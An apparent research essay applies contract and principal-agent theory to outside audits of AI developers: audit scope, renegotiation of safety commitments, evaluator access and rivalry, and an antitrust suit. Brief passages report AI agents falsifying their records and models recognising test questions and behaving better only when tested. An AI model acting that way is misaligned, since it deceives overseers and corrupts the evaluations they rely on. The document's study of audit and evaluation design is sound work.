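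Managers who follow their own judgement are right five times in eight. When investors see only whether the decision was right, a success raises the probability they assign to the manager being good from 1/2 to 3/5, and a failure lowers it to 2/5. The manager wants to be right, so he follows his judgement.

When investors can also see the trade, even a manager who expects a rise will sell. Suppose managers followed their judgement. Before a fall, a manager who sold would be good with probability 2/3, and one who held would certainly be bad. Before a rise, the probability of being good would be 1/2 whether he sold or held. Selling therefore never makes a manager look worse than holding, and may make him look better. Because all managers sell, they are right only half the time as a group, and investors learn nothing about who is good.

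The problem comes from the managers' uneven skill. If good managers could also recognise a coming rise at least three times in four, they would follow their judgement even with investors watching. Prat proves that hiding the decision is best exactly when one judgement would be much better evidence of ability than the other. In these cases the principal would also gain most by looking at the decision afterwards, so she is most tempted to break a promise not to look.

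Unlike watching a manager's decisions, seeing his results discourages him from ignoring his own judgement, because doing so risks an obvious failure. The more likely a principal is to see the results, the more safely she can watch the decisions too. Prat suggests this may be why open-government laws often keep documents secret until officials have made a decision.

Prat also cites a 1992 study of American investment funds, in which pension funds earned less on shares than mutual funds did, although professional investors watched the pension funds more closely. This fits his theory, but other differences between the two kinds of fund could also explain it.

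### Later work

*Better monitoring …Worse outcome?* (Zhu 2024) shows another way that information can do harm. It studies firms that collect data about workers that no contract can refer to, and that use this data as they see fit. Some improvements in monitoring tempt the firm to punish too often. Workers then insist on contracts with only small punishments, and they work less because the threat is weaker. In Crémer's model, better information also gives workers less reason to make an effort, but there it does so because the principal punishes too rarely.

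An earlier version, *Better Monitoring . . . Worse Productivity?* (Zhu 2019), finds that the harmful kind of information gives workers a strong incentive but has weak statistical power. Checking on workers less often can reduce this imbalance, even though it produces less information.

In *Arm's length relationships without moral hazard*, Crémer (2009) extends his original idea to agents who have private information instead of a choice about effort. He shows that a principal who receives less information can give these agents stronger incentives to reveal what they know.

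Halac reaches a more mixed conclusion about informal agreements, which the parties honor because they value the relationship. If the agent cannot see the returns on a principal's investment, the principal can keep more of them for herself, but she has more difficulty using the investment to improve the agent's incentives. Whether the returns should be visible depends on who has the bargaining power.

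Delaying an observation can be enough, as in the mechanism of Attar and colleagues. The owner with two roofs could also safely learn how able her first builder was once she had irrevocably hired someone for the second roof.

### What the results have in common

The models in which ignorance helps the principal differ a good deal, but they share five conditions:

- **She cannot bind herself to ignore what she learns.** If she could, the benchmark would apply and extra information would do no harm.
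- **The agent can foresee how she will use the information, and acts accordingly.** Able builders stop taking care only because they expect to keep the job after a leak. Information that surprised them would not change what they had already done.
- **She still sees something that depends on the agent's behaviour.** The owner sees the leak or the labourers, the government sees which timetable the ferry runs, and investors see their returns. An owner who saw nothing at all could not reward or punish anyone.
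- **She cannot easily look later, and the agent knows this.** Otherwise she will be tempted to look once the agent has acted, and an agent who expects her to look will behave as if she already had.
- **The better behaviour is worth more than the lost information.** Not seeing ability costs the owner 0.02 dry roofs on the second house and gains her 0.20 on the first. If effort mattered less to her, or choosing the right builder mattered more, she would do better to look.

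## Does a narrower audit make a developer's commitment harder to renegotiate?

Suppose a developer sells its model to a group of hospitals. Under their contract, an external evaluator tests the safety filters of each new version. If the filters fail, the hospitals wait three months before they install that version, and the developer loses three months' fees. The hospitals and the developer could still agree to go ahead after a failed test. The theory of renegotiation suggests an argument that they are less likely to do so if the evaluator looks at less:

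1. A commitment binds only if a bad finding has a costly consequence.
2. Once there is a bad finding, those who could waive the consequence may prefer to.
3. Further information gives them reasons to waive it.
4. A narrower audit keeps that information from them.

So a narrower audit makes the commitment firmer.

Contract theorists already accept a similar idea. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) lists the reasons why contracts leave things out. Most are limits of foresight or cost, but one is "strategic ambiguity", in which the parties omit something they could have written down because including it would distort their behaviour in areas that no contract can cover.

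### The four premises

The premise that a bad finding must have negative consequences for the developer is hard to dispute. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models an AI vendor and its customer. In the model, the vendor meets the minimum visible requirement, such as documentation, and then reduces harm only as far as the expected penalty makes worthwhile. Without a penalty, it does nothing beyond the minimum. Real developers may also act from conscience or to avoid embarrassment, so the premise is safe only if the consequences include more than financial losses.

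The hospitals may well prefer to waive the delay, because by the time of the test they may have trained their staff on the new version, and waiting would hurt them too. But some waivers are sensible. Parties sometimes leave a contract incomplete because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate then. Bolton and Scharfstein (1996), in *Optimal Debt Structure and the Number of Creditors*, found a similar trade-off in company debt. Making a loan hard to renegotiate deters managers from defaulting, but it is costly when the default was beyond their control. Similarly, if hospitals could never waive the delay, a typing error in the test would make them wait three months.

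The third premise depends on what the information is about. Suppose waiting costs the hospitals $3 million, installing a version with a real flaw costs them $6 million, and two-thirds of failed tests reveal a real flaw. The other third come from faults in the test. If the hospitals know only that the filters failed, installing the version anyway would cost them 2/3 × $6 million = $4 million on average, so they wait.

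Suppose the evaluator also finds out why the filters failed. The hospitals then waive the delay if the test was faulty and enforce it if the flaw was real. They waive it more often than before, but the developer has just as much reason to avoid real flaws, because each one still leads to a delay and more care would not have prevented the faulty tests.

Suppose instead that the hospitals learn how good the new version is, and realise that they would lose 5 by waiting. They would go ahead after any failure, even one caused by a real flaw, because they would lose only 4 by going ahead with the flaw. A developer with a very useful model will foresee this and take less care over its filters. It would therefore help if the hospitals did not know how good the new version is, as ignorance helps in Crémer's model.

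Learning how much they need the product therefore weakens the hospitals' threat, while learning what the developer did does not. A narrower safety audit mostly removes information about what the developer did, but the hospitals can still find out from their own doctors how useful the model is.

Ignorance can also weaken a threat. If only 40% of failed tests revealed a real flaw, going ahead would cost 2.4 on average, compared with 3 for waiting. Hospitals that knew nothing more would waive the delay every time, and only the evaluator's explanation could persuade them to enforce it when the flaw was real. Narrowing the audit therefore helps only if the uninformed party would carry out the threat.

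The fourth premise doesn't account for what the developer itself can tell the hospitals. If its model failed because of a faulty test, the developer will say so and offer the logs, whatever the audit covered, but if the model passed by luck, the developer will probably say nothing. A narrow audit therefore tends to keep the hospitals from learning bad news more than it keeps them from hearing excuses. It can block excuses only if the hospitals have no way to check what the developer tells them, and in that case it blocks honest excuses too.

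### Who would do the waiving

The argument needs somebody who can waive the consequence and whom a narrower audit would keep ignorant.

| Who could waive | Would a narrower audit keep it ignorant? | Does the argument survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | No, because it has the records | No |
| Evaluator | Partly | Only if its verdict triggers the consequence |
| Regulator | Only if it cannot demand more | Rarely |
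| Customer | Often | Sometimes, if it can afford to carry out the threat |

Most safety commitments belong in the first row. The developer knows its own systems and can revise a voluntary policy alone, as Anthropic did with its pause promise. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) tracked 710 commitments across successive versions of twelve developers' safety policies. In 230 of the 306 cases (75%) where an existing commitment changed materially, the developer had weakened it, removed it or moved it somewhere less binding.

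Developers published some account of the revisions that contained 392 material changes, including new commitments. Readers could not have identified 252 of these changes (64%) from the accounts, although the accounts contained hints of about half of the 252. Readers would have missed 70% of weakened commitments, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. For example, OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". The next version kept only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and OpenAI did not mention this change in its twelve-item list of changes.

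Language models did much of the coding for the study, and its author was the only person who checked it. The exact percentages are therefore less certain than the direction of the result, which held up when other models coded a sample. A narrower audit would not prevent such revisions and would probably make them easier, because fewer outsiders would know enough to object.

A company could try to limit what its own decision-makers know by leaving the release decision to a board committee that sees only "pass" or "fail". But the committee can ask for more detail, and executives who want the release will willingly provide it.

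An evaluator can waive a consequence by passing a developer that narrowly failed. Theory does offer some support here for hiding information from the evaluator. Taylor and Yildirim (2011), in *Subjective Performance and the Value of Blind Evaluation*, study an evaluator who cannot commit in advance to a standard for accepting projects, but can choose whether to see how able the applicant is. If she sees it, her standard varies too much with ability and is too strict for less able applicants, whereas a blind review holds everyone to one standard.

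In a blind review, the evaluator examines the project without knowing whose it is. For AI, this would mean hiding the developer's name and the cost of a delay from evaluators while letting them test the model as thoroughly as they like. However, there are so few leading developers that an evaluator would often recognise the model anyway, and an embedded evaluator almost certainly would.

A developer may not gain from a lenient evaluator. In *The Perils of Friendly Oversight* (Gerardi, Grillo and Monzon), experts review proposals that their proponents can work to improve. An expert who favours a proposal can make approval less likely, because scrutiny is part of what motivates the proponent to work on it.

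Regulators can usually ask for more information later, and developers know they will be tempted to. The best field evidence also suggests that a regulator does better by using what it knows. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with an environmental regulator in India to double the rate of factory inspections, assigning the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. When the regulator chose where to go, it concentrated on the plants it expected to be dirtiest, visiting some of them ten times a year and half of all plants less than once a year. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the inspections the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. They also found that the regulator's information was poor and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. The study is only indirect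 evidence against limiting what a regulator knows, because it examined which plants inspectors visit, not whether they forgive what they find.

The customer fits the theory best. It has a contract, the developer cannot change the terms alone, and it may know little about the model's inner workings. But a customer that has built its work around a model may be unable to enforce anything, however little it knows. Burnat and Davidson give an example in which the chance of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing:

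| Setting | Chance of harm |
|---|---|
| Switching is very costly; no independent audit | 37% |
| Switching is cheaper; no independent audit | 27% |
| Switching is cheaper; strong independent audit | 0% |

In this model, more auditing makes the vendor more careful. By its formulas, an audit less than half as strong as the one in the last row would reduce the chance of harm to zero, even with the highest switching cost. But the model assumes that a regulator applies the penalty whenever there is evidence, so nobody can waive it. It therefore shows that wider audits help when the penalty is guaranteed, but doesn't cover cases where the penalty could be waived.

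A narrower audit therefore makes a developer's commitment harder to renegotiate when the customer would enforce the contract on the narrow finding alone, can bear the consequences of enforcing it, and would relent if it saw what a broader audit would reveal. Public safety commitments do not meet these conditions.

### Work moves to whatever the audit measures

Even where a narrower audit makes a threat firmer, it may lead the developer to neglect work that the audit doesn't measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider an agent with several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. Their main example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. She may spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity or clear writing. They also mention a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 giving her geography pupils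 the answers to a state test.

In the version with two tasks, where the principal can measure only the first, the best reward for each unit of the measured task is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + *r*σ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)].

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more work on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly the cost of each task rises as the agent does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much work on one task adds to the cost of the other. The agent's dislike of risk is *r*, and σ² is the measurement error. If the tasks compete for the same time, C₁₂ is positive and the best reward is smaller, possibly even negative. If work on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the best reward is larger.

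In the extreme case, the agent cares only about the total amount of work, and the job is worthless without the unmeasured task. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is then the best linear contract, even for a risk-neutral agent. Any reward for the measured task would lead the agent to abandon the unmeasured one. With a fixed wage, the agent still does a comfortable amount of work and is willing to divide it as the principal asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this is why contracts for home remodelling seldom penalise delays, although contracts for commercial buildings often do. A commercial buyer can specify and check the quality of the work, while a homeowner who penalised delays might get poor work delivered on time.

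The same thing could happen to the developer with the hospital contract. Suppose it can assign safety staff either to the filters in its product or to monitoring the AI agents it uses internally. With nobody working on them, each area has an expected harm of 40. Every two people assigned to an area halve the harm there. The developer would employ four people for its own reasons and is willing to divide them equally. A threat that it believes makes it employ eight. These numbers are invented, but they show how the two effects combine:

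| Arrangement | Staff on filters | Staff on monitoring | Total expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad audit, but the hospitals waive the delay | 2 | 2 | 20 + 20 = 40 |
| Audit of filters only; the hospitals enforce the delay | 8 | 0 | 2.5 + 40 = 42.5 |
| Audit of filters only; two people must stay on monitoring | 6 | 2 | 5 + 20 = 25 |
| Broad audit, and nobody can waive the delay | 4 | 4 | 10 + 10 = 20 |

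The narrow audit makes the threat credible and doubles the safety staff, but total harm goes up because all of them work on the filters. The narrow audit would do better than the broad one with a waiver if the harm from unmonitored agents started below 35 instead of at 40, or if the developer could not move its monitoring staff. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly recommend, for jobs in general, giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one worker and the rest to another. A developer could set aside a fixed budget for safety work that no evaluator examines, but someone would have to check that it had done so.

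The best arrangement in the table combines a broad audit with a consequence that nobody can waive. A narrow audit is at most a substitute for such a consequence when none is available.

### Facts that nobody was looking for

In these models, the principal knows from the start what could go wrong and how likely it is, but AI evaluators often look for problems that nobody has thought of yet. METR learned that OpenAI's agents had falsified their records only when it received a wider set of transcripts. No promise covered that behaviour, so a firmer promise could not have prevented it.

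deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, uses an earlier result that puts a number on what a narrow test can miss. If an audit never reaches a share ρ of the situations in which people use a system, then in the worst case the decision based on it falls short of the best possible decision by at least ρ/2. Precision elsewhere does not help. For example, an evaluator that tests a medical model only in English, when 30% of patients write in other languages, leaves a possible shortfall of at least 0.15, on a scale where 1 means that the system fails every time. Testing the English answers ten times as thoroughly would not reduce it.

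The same paper also gives a good reason, unrelated to renegotiation, for asking narrow questions. An audit that samples all users in proportion will include few members of any small group. If a reliable finding about one group takes 300 cases, and the group makes up 1% of users, the audit needs about 30,000 cases. An evaluator with three weeks may do better to study only that group and say so.

More inspection can also discourage the inspected party from producing information. In *Regulating a Model* (Leitner and Yilmaz, 2017), a bank may build several models of its own risks and choose which to show its regulator. The regulator can discover the others by monitoring the bank, but the bank then produces less information. By analogy, a developer that expects outsiders to read every internal test might run fewer tests. Leitner and Yilmaz find that close monitoring is still best when the bank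 gains either a great deal or very little from producing more information. AI developers probably gain a great deal, because they need tests to improve their products, so the risk of fewer tests is a weak reason to limit what evaluators see.

It also matters who chooses what to leave out. In the theory, the principal designs the contract to suit her own purposes. Burnat and Davidson point out that in practice the parties can negotiate an audit's data, metrics and publication rights. A developer that negotiates for a narrow audit is likely to leave out what it least wants an outsider to find, whether or not that makes its commitment harder to renegotiate.

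### A release test that allows no excuses

Suppose a developer promises not to release a model that gives usable help with more than 5% of a set of dangerous requests. The evaluator sees only the model's answers. It doesn't know that the developer plans to check customers' identities, or that a second filter will screen the answers. It reports only "pass" or "fail".

This example is close to the best case for the argument. The developer cannot persuade the evaluator that the identity checks make up for a weak model, because the evaluator has no authority to consider them. If the hospitals' contract lets them install only models that have passed, the developer has a strong reason to get the model right before the test.

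But the evaluator also doesn't know facts that make a pass less meaningful. The developer may have trained the model on similar questions, or the model may have recognised the test. If the developer made the promise only to the public, it can still release the model after a "fail", and nobody outside the company will know enough to judge its excuse.

Retests can undo the promise even if nobody waives it. Suppose a model exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the developer may make trivial changes and try again, the model's chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. deVadoss discusses a stricter rule that halves the permitted chance of a lucky pass with each attempt, which keeps the total below 5% however often the developer tries. The drawback is that each attempt also becomes harder for good models to pass. Eventually a model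 has to answer every question correctly, and one that errs once in 100 answers has only about a 5% chance of doing that on a 300-question test.

The parties can keep most of the commitment's firmness without hiding the context from the evaluator. Before the test, they can limit the number of attempts and list the excuses they will accept, such as a fault in the test that a second evaluator confirms. The evaluator can then investigate why the model failed and report everything it finds, but only an excuse on the list changes the result. The list would exclude the cost of the delay and the developer's reputation.

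### A threshold with redacted evidence

Suppose a developer promises to add expensive safeguards once AI has doubled the speed of its research. An evaluator with full access concludes that this has happened, but the developer redacts the evidence, much as Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment in November. The public learns the conclusion but not the reasons for it.

The developer decides whether to add the safeguards, and it has all the evidence even when the audit is redacted. Redaction keeps the facts from critics who could make it embarrassing for the developer to break its promise. It might make the promise firmer if the public, rather than the developer, could waive the safeguards, because people who saw the details might find grounds to relent, for instance that the extra speed came mostly from harmless improvements to office software.

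Redaction also makes it easier to dispute whether the threshold applies, because if the developer says the evaluator has misread the data, nobody else can check. A vague threshold makes this worse. Zhu found that Google DeepMind had changed a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The old text gave twice the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example, and the new text refers only to "historical rates". Google said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its definitions. If the policy contains a number, an outsider who knows only an evaluator's estimate can at least compare the two.

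Redacted evidence could support a firm promise if someone other than the developer controlled the consequence. For example, the contract might require a bank to pay out a deposit when the evaluator certifies that the developer has crossed the threshold and missed the deadline for adding the safeguards. The bank would need to see only the certificate. Everyone would then depend on the evaluator's honesty and competence, which is an argument for giving the evaluator very broad access.

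### Other ways to make a promise firmer

The parties can delay information instead of giving it up. The hospitals could first be told only that the test was a "fail", and receive the full report only after renewing the licence for their old version for three months. By then they could no longer go ahead, even if the failure had a good excuse. With the original figures, they would wait needlessly after a third of failed tests, at an average cost of 1 per failure, but they would eventually learn everything the evaluator had found.

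deVadoss proposes another kind of delay, which prevents a model from behaving well only when someone is testing it. Suppose a model errs in 10% of ordinary cases. If it recognises 90% of test questions and errs 80% less often on those, its measured error rate is 10% × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 2.8%. Under the proposal, the evaluator instead chooses a random sample of real uses in advance and publishes the list in scrambled form. After the model has handled all the cases, the evaluator unscrambles the list and someone judges the results. The model cannot tell which cases count, and the evaluator cannot change the sample after seeing the outcomes. The judge must be independent of the developer, and the paper tests its methods only on simulated data. The scheme makes the finding more reliable but does not by itself stop anyone from waiving the consequence.

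A penalty is harder to waive if it is owed to a third party who must consent to any change in the contract. The bank that held the builder's deposit had no such right. Suppose the developer deposits three months' fees, and the contract gives the money to a patients' charity if the filters fail. The charity would have to agree to any change, and it has no reason to give up the money for nothing. However much the hospitals and the evaluator know, they can't waive the penalty without the charity.

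The deposit also needs to be public. Li (2026), in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, studies people who make promises when others cannot see how tempted they will be to break them. In one example, a borrower offers an interest rate, and if she defaults, a court gives the lender whatever she owns. If the lender knows she owns 0.75, she can credibly offer 50% and borrow 0.5. If he knows she owns only 0.24, she can credibly offer at most 20%, and she borrows 0.2. If he cannot tell which kind of borrower she is, both kinds borrow 0.2 at 20%, however rare the poorer borrowers are.

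A developer whose board would never release a dangerous model may similarly get no credit for this, because outsiders cannot tell it apart from a developer whose board would give way. Li's result implies that only measures that rule out the worst case help. A published deposit does this by setting a minimum cost for breaking the promise. The result applies to a single deal. Earlier studies of long-running relationships, in which a good reputation brings future business, reached the opposite conclusion.

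Several parties are harder to win over than one. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) describes a bank that lends 1 to a project and then discovers that the project is poor and needs another 1 to finish. Suppose the finished project pays 3 with probability *a*, which the bank can raise by supervising the project at a cost of 2*a*². The bank's best choice is *a* = 0.75, which gives it an expected 2.25 − 1.125 = 1.125 after the cost of supervision. The first loan is already lost, so the bank lends again to gain 0.125. Owners of poor projects expect this and apply for loans.

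If the first bank has no money left, it must persuade a second bank to lend, and the second bank cannot see how well the first has supervised. If the second bank expected *a* = 0.75, it would ask for 1.33 on success. The first bank would then keep only 1.67 and supervise less, so *a* would fall to about 0.42. The second bank would foresee this and ask for 2.4, which would reduce *a* to 0.15. Even the whole 3 would then not repay the loan on average, so the second bank refuses. This makes the threat to stop credible, and owners of poor projects stay away, but good projects that take a long time may also fail to get money.

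The second bank's ignorance helps here, as the argument for narrow audits would predict. But the bank is ignorant of the other lender's work, and the threat is credible because continuing requires money from both lenders. Using several evaluators has a comparable effect only if all must agree to a waiver. If each of five evaluators would independently agree 80% of the time, all five would agree only 33% of the time. If the developer needs only one to consent and can ask them in turn, it will get a waiver almost every time.

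Requiring many consents also blocks waivers that everyone should want. *The Design of Corporate Debt Structure and Bankruptcy* (2010) reports that negotiations to rescue a company in debt are usually quite difficult, and get harder as the number of creditors increases. One important reason is that a single creditor can hold out for better terms.

Publishing the rule in advance takes fewer resources than any of these. deVadoss suggests that the rule state the exact version of the system, the claim and its limits, the permitted error rate, an expiry date, and what happens when the claim fails. A developer can still change a published rule, so it also needs to publish the changes in a form that people can follow. Zhu found five material changes between versions 3.0 and 3.1 of Anthropic's policy. The marked-up copy showed all five, but Anthropic's written summaries left out two. Anthropic did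 not publish a marked-up copy for the much larger revision to version 3.0, which dropped the pause promise.

### The evidence so far

No published study appears to have tested whether the scope of an AI audit affects how well a developer keeps its promises. Zhu's data record how commitments changed but not what evaluators were allowed to examine. A researcher could add that information and test whether developers weaken commitments that outsiders audit closely more or less often than others. The results would be hard to interpret, because developers may agree to close audits only of the promises they already expect to keep.

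The closest laboratory evidence concerns a related problem, in which one person invests in a joint project and the other can then demand a larger share of the proceeds. In theory, hiding the size of the investment should encourage people to invest more, because a partner who cannot see how much there is to take has to demand less. *Does Making Specific Investments Unobservable Boost Investment Incentives?* (Sloof, Oosterbeek and Sonnemans, 2007) tested this prediction. Hiding the investment had roughly the predicted effect when the situation left little room for fairness, but it did not increase investment when people had more opportunity to reward each other for behaving fairly.

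Sloof and colleagues had expected that secrecy might interfere with fairness, because people cannot reward generosity they don't see. Developers and evaluators also depend on goodwill, as METR has acknowledged about its own work. If a developer keeps some promises because outsiders notice and give it credit, a narrower audit could remove that motive too.

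## Competition among developers and among evaluators

A developer that gives outside evaluators access must alone spend the staff time, delay its releases and risk leaks. Its rivals share the benefit, because some people who hear that outsiders have looked closely at one AI company will trust the whole industry a little more. Each developer therefore has a reason to leave outside evaluation to the others, even if all of them would prefer that the whole industry gave evaluators access.

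### The access game

Suppose there are two developers. A developer that provides deep access loses 3, but the access increases public trust in both developers, which is worth 2 to each. If only one provides access, it gets 2 − 3 = −1 and its rival gets 2. If both do, each gets 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. If neither does, each gets 0.

A developer is better off by 1 if it offers no access, whatever its rival does. It gets 2 instead of 1 if the rival offers access, and 0 instead of −1 if the rival doesn't. So neither offers access and both get 0, although each would get 1 if both offered it. The loss is larger with more developers. With six, one developer's access would be worth 12 to the group and cost 3, and still nobody would provide it.

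Now suppose customers or regulators give a reward of 2 to any developer that offers deep access. For example, hospitals might prefer that developer's products.

| Who offers deep access | Without a reward | With a reward of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 each | 3 each |
| Only one | −1 for that developer, 2 for its rival | 1 for that developer, 2 for its rival |
| Neither | 0 each | 0 each |

Each developer now gains 1 by offering access, whatever the other does, so both offer it. Any reward above 1 has this effect, even if it comes at the rival's expense. If a developer that offers access alone takes customers worth 2 from the other, it ends up with 1 and its rival with 0. Both then offer access to keep their customers, and each gets 1.

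The reward has to depend on the access itself. If customers see only an announcement, a developer can make the announcement and then provide thin access that adds nothing to public trust. Deep access brings the developer 2 from the reward and 2 from public trust but costs 3, for a net gain of 1. Thin access brings only the reward of 2, so it is more profitable if it costs less than 1.

Developers release new models every few months, so each could also threaten to withdraw evaluators' access if the other does. A developer that withdraws access then gets a payoff of 2 instead of 1 in that round, and 0 in every later round. It does better to keep providing access if each round has more than an even chance of being followed by another. But a developer can only respond to a cut in access that it notices, and most evaluation agreements are confidential.

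### Short tests and valuable secrets

No developer has published figures on what it loses or gains by granting deep access, so nobody can check the game against real data. There is some evidence of competitive pressure, though. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, mentions a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several leading developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. Their concern was the pace of research, but granting access also slows a developer down if a release has to wait for the evaluator.

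SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for testing GPT-6 Astra before its release, but SecureBio got four, NPR reported. SecureBio also reduced the scope of its assessment. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI models can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. He expected the shortage of time to get worse.

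It is harder to establish how far testing time has fallen since 2025. SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and six calendar days with Astra that September. METR's testing time, however, rose from one week to two during 2025. These figures cover different models and tests, so they don't establish a trend.

All of these periods are short, however, compared with the time evaluators get when their work isn't holding up a launch. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying the speed of its research, and Apollo's team is to spend four months inside OpenAI. A developer in a race would ration time this way, because a day of testing sets it back most just before a release.

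Fear of leaks also makes developers more reluctant to grant access. One proposal in the October negotiations would have barred embedded evaluators from working at two developers at once. This might persuade a developer to show more, but it would also leave fewer evaluators available. Few organisations can do what METR does, so a developer that signed it exclusively would deprive other developers of its services. METR could also no longer compare several developers from the inside, as it did for its *Frontier Risk Report*. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so no such bar seems to apply to the whole organisation, though the contracts may still prevent individual employees from working at both.

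Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* points out that every new capability can help to justify a share sale or a funding round. Delay is therefore expensive, and a damaging report shortly before the sale would cost even more. But investors also want to know that a company won't cause a disaster, so a favourable report becomes more valuable too. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentions that Amodei's September proposals could be read as marketing for the share sale, though he takes Amodei at his word.

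A developer in this position has reason to want outside evaluators and also control over what they publish, as Reuters' sources said both companies did in early October.

### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. He said the company would do this "unilaterally", according to The Guardian's *We must slow the pace*, and warned that commercial incentives could drive a "race to the bottom". Altman replied that day that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed with Amodei, but neither was reported to have made a commitment on evaluators. At the end of the month, executives of Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia joined Anthropic and OpenAI in signing the White House accord, which includes a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

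The basic game would not have predicted Altman's reply, because once Anthropic had promised access, OpenAI could have benefited from the extra public trust without making a promise of its own. One explanation is that replying protected OpenAI's reputation. A researcher had just resigned from Anthropic with a warning about human extinction, the Hugging Face breach was still in the news, and a company that stayed silent after its main rival's pledge would have looked bad.

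The cost of access can also depend partly on what the rival does. Suppose that 2 of the 3 that access costs a developer is business it loses when testing delays its release, and that it keeps this business if its rival waits as well. If both offer access, each gets 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. A developer that holds back while the other offers access gets only 2. Each therefore prefers to offer access if it expects the other to, and to hold back if it doesn't. A public pledge may be enough to get both to offer access, because it changes what the other side expects. It isn't enough if a developer can gain more than 1 by releasing its model while its rival waits.

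Amodei and Altman may also have pledged access simply because they thought it was right. Promises are easy to make, so the agreements that followed are better evidence of their motives than the pledges. Anthropic's agreement with METR came close to what Amodei had promised. OpenAI's terms fell well short of the "employee-like access" that Altman had endorsed, as one would expect if the public rewards announcing access more reliably than granting it.

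Developers can also trade access to their models. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of tests on each other's models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Both relaxed some of their usual safeguards for the tests. Anthropic found worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse, but judged o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own models. OpenAI found that the Claude 4 models did less well when testers tried to get round their safety training.

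A rival developer has no fee to lose by reporting a flaw. But the exercise covered only public models, and a developer would reveal far more by letting its main competitor study an unreleased one.

### The antitrust suit

Two developers stuck in the basic game could agree that both will offer deep access, but US antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors. On 18 September 2026, six days after the pledges, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs, who hope to represent paying subscribers nationwide, argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that subscribers will get less for their money, Huamani reports. As evidence, they cite the public replies to Amodei on 12 September and the employees' statement from July.

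The plaintiffs accept that any of these companies may slow down on its own, and that the companies may ask Congress for regulation or even for an exemption from antitrust law. They object to rivals privately agreeing to slow down. Their complaint, quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, says competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". Their lead lawyer argues that private deals would also be bad for safety, because they would leave it to powerful companies serving their own interests.

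The suit is about the pace of development, not evaluators, and a complaint shows only what the plaintiffs allege. Still, it gives some idea of which terms would be risky for developers to agree on with each other. Anthropic promised access unilaterally, and the plaintiffs' reasoning would allow OpenAI to match that promise if it decided to do so by itself. If the two agreed to show evaluators the same kinds of records, subscribers would find it hard to say what they had lost. The term that evaluators most need looks riskier. If the companies agreed not to release a model until an evaluator had spent 20 business days with it, they would delay new products by up to a month, which is much closer to what the plaintiffs attack.

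Developers could also use common terms against evaluators. If the leading developers agreed that no evaluator may publish without approval, an evaluator that refused could not turn to another leading developer. This is a good reason to keep any exemption narrow. Evaluators might face a similar problem if they jointly refused to do four-day tests, since they also compete with one another.

In his essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate discussions between developers, or at least to permit them with a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work. Both may be right, because neither company needs a waiver to sign a contract with METR, but they would be safer with one before discussing how long all developers should test. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, has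 said there is "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Even if the suit fails, the companies' lawyers will probably discourage talks about common terms while it is pending.

A law that required deep access from every developer would make an agreement unnecessary, because no developer could gain by withholding it. Amodei had already argued in June 2026 for binding rules that would require technical testing of advanced models, as the US Federal Aviation Administration requires for aircraft.

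### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Evaluators compete for money, skilled staff and above all access, which the developer controls. Even a state evaluator can be left out, as the UK's AISI was with Mythos 5.1. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power and can almost dictate terms. If one evaluator turns down a four-day test, the developer can ask another.

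Whether a developer prefers a lenient evaluator depends on whether readers can tell lenient evaluators from strict ones. Suppose a strict evaluator passes half of all models, a lenient one passes 90%, and a bad report is worth −6 to the developer. If readers can tell the two apart, a pass might be worth 10 from the strict evaluator and only 2 from the lenient one. The developer then gets an average of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2 from the strict evaluator and 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 6 = 1.2 from the lenient one, so it prefers the strict one. If readers can't tell them apart, and a pass from either is worth 6, the developer gets an average of 0 from the strict evaluator and 4.8 from the lenient one, so it prefers the lenient one.

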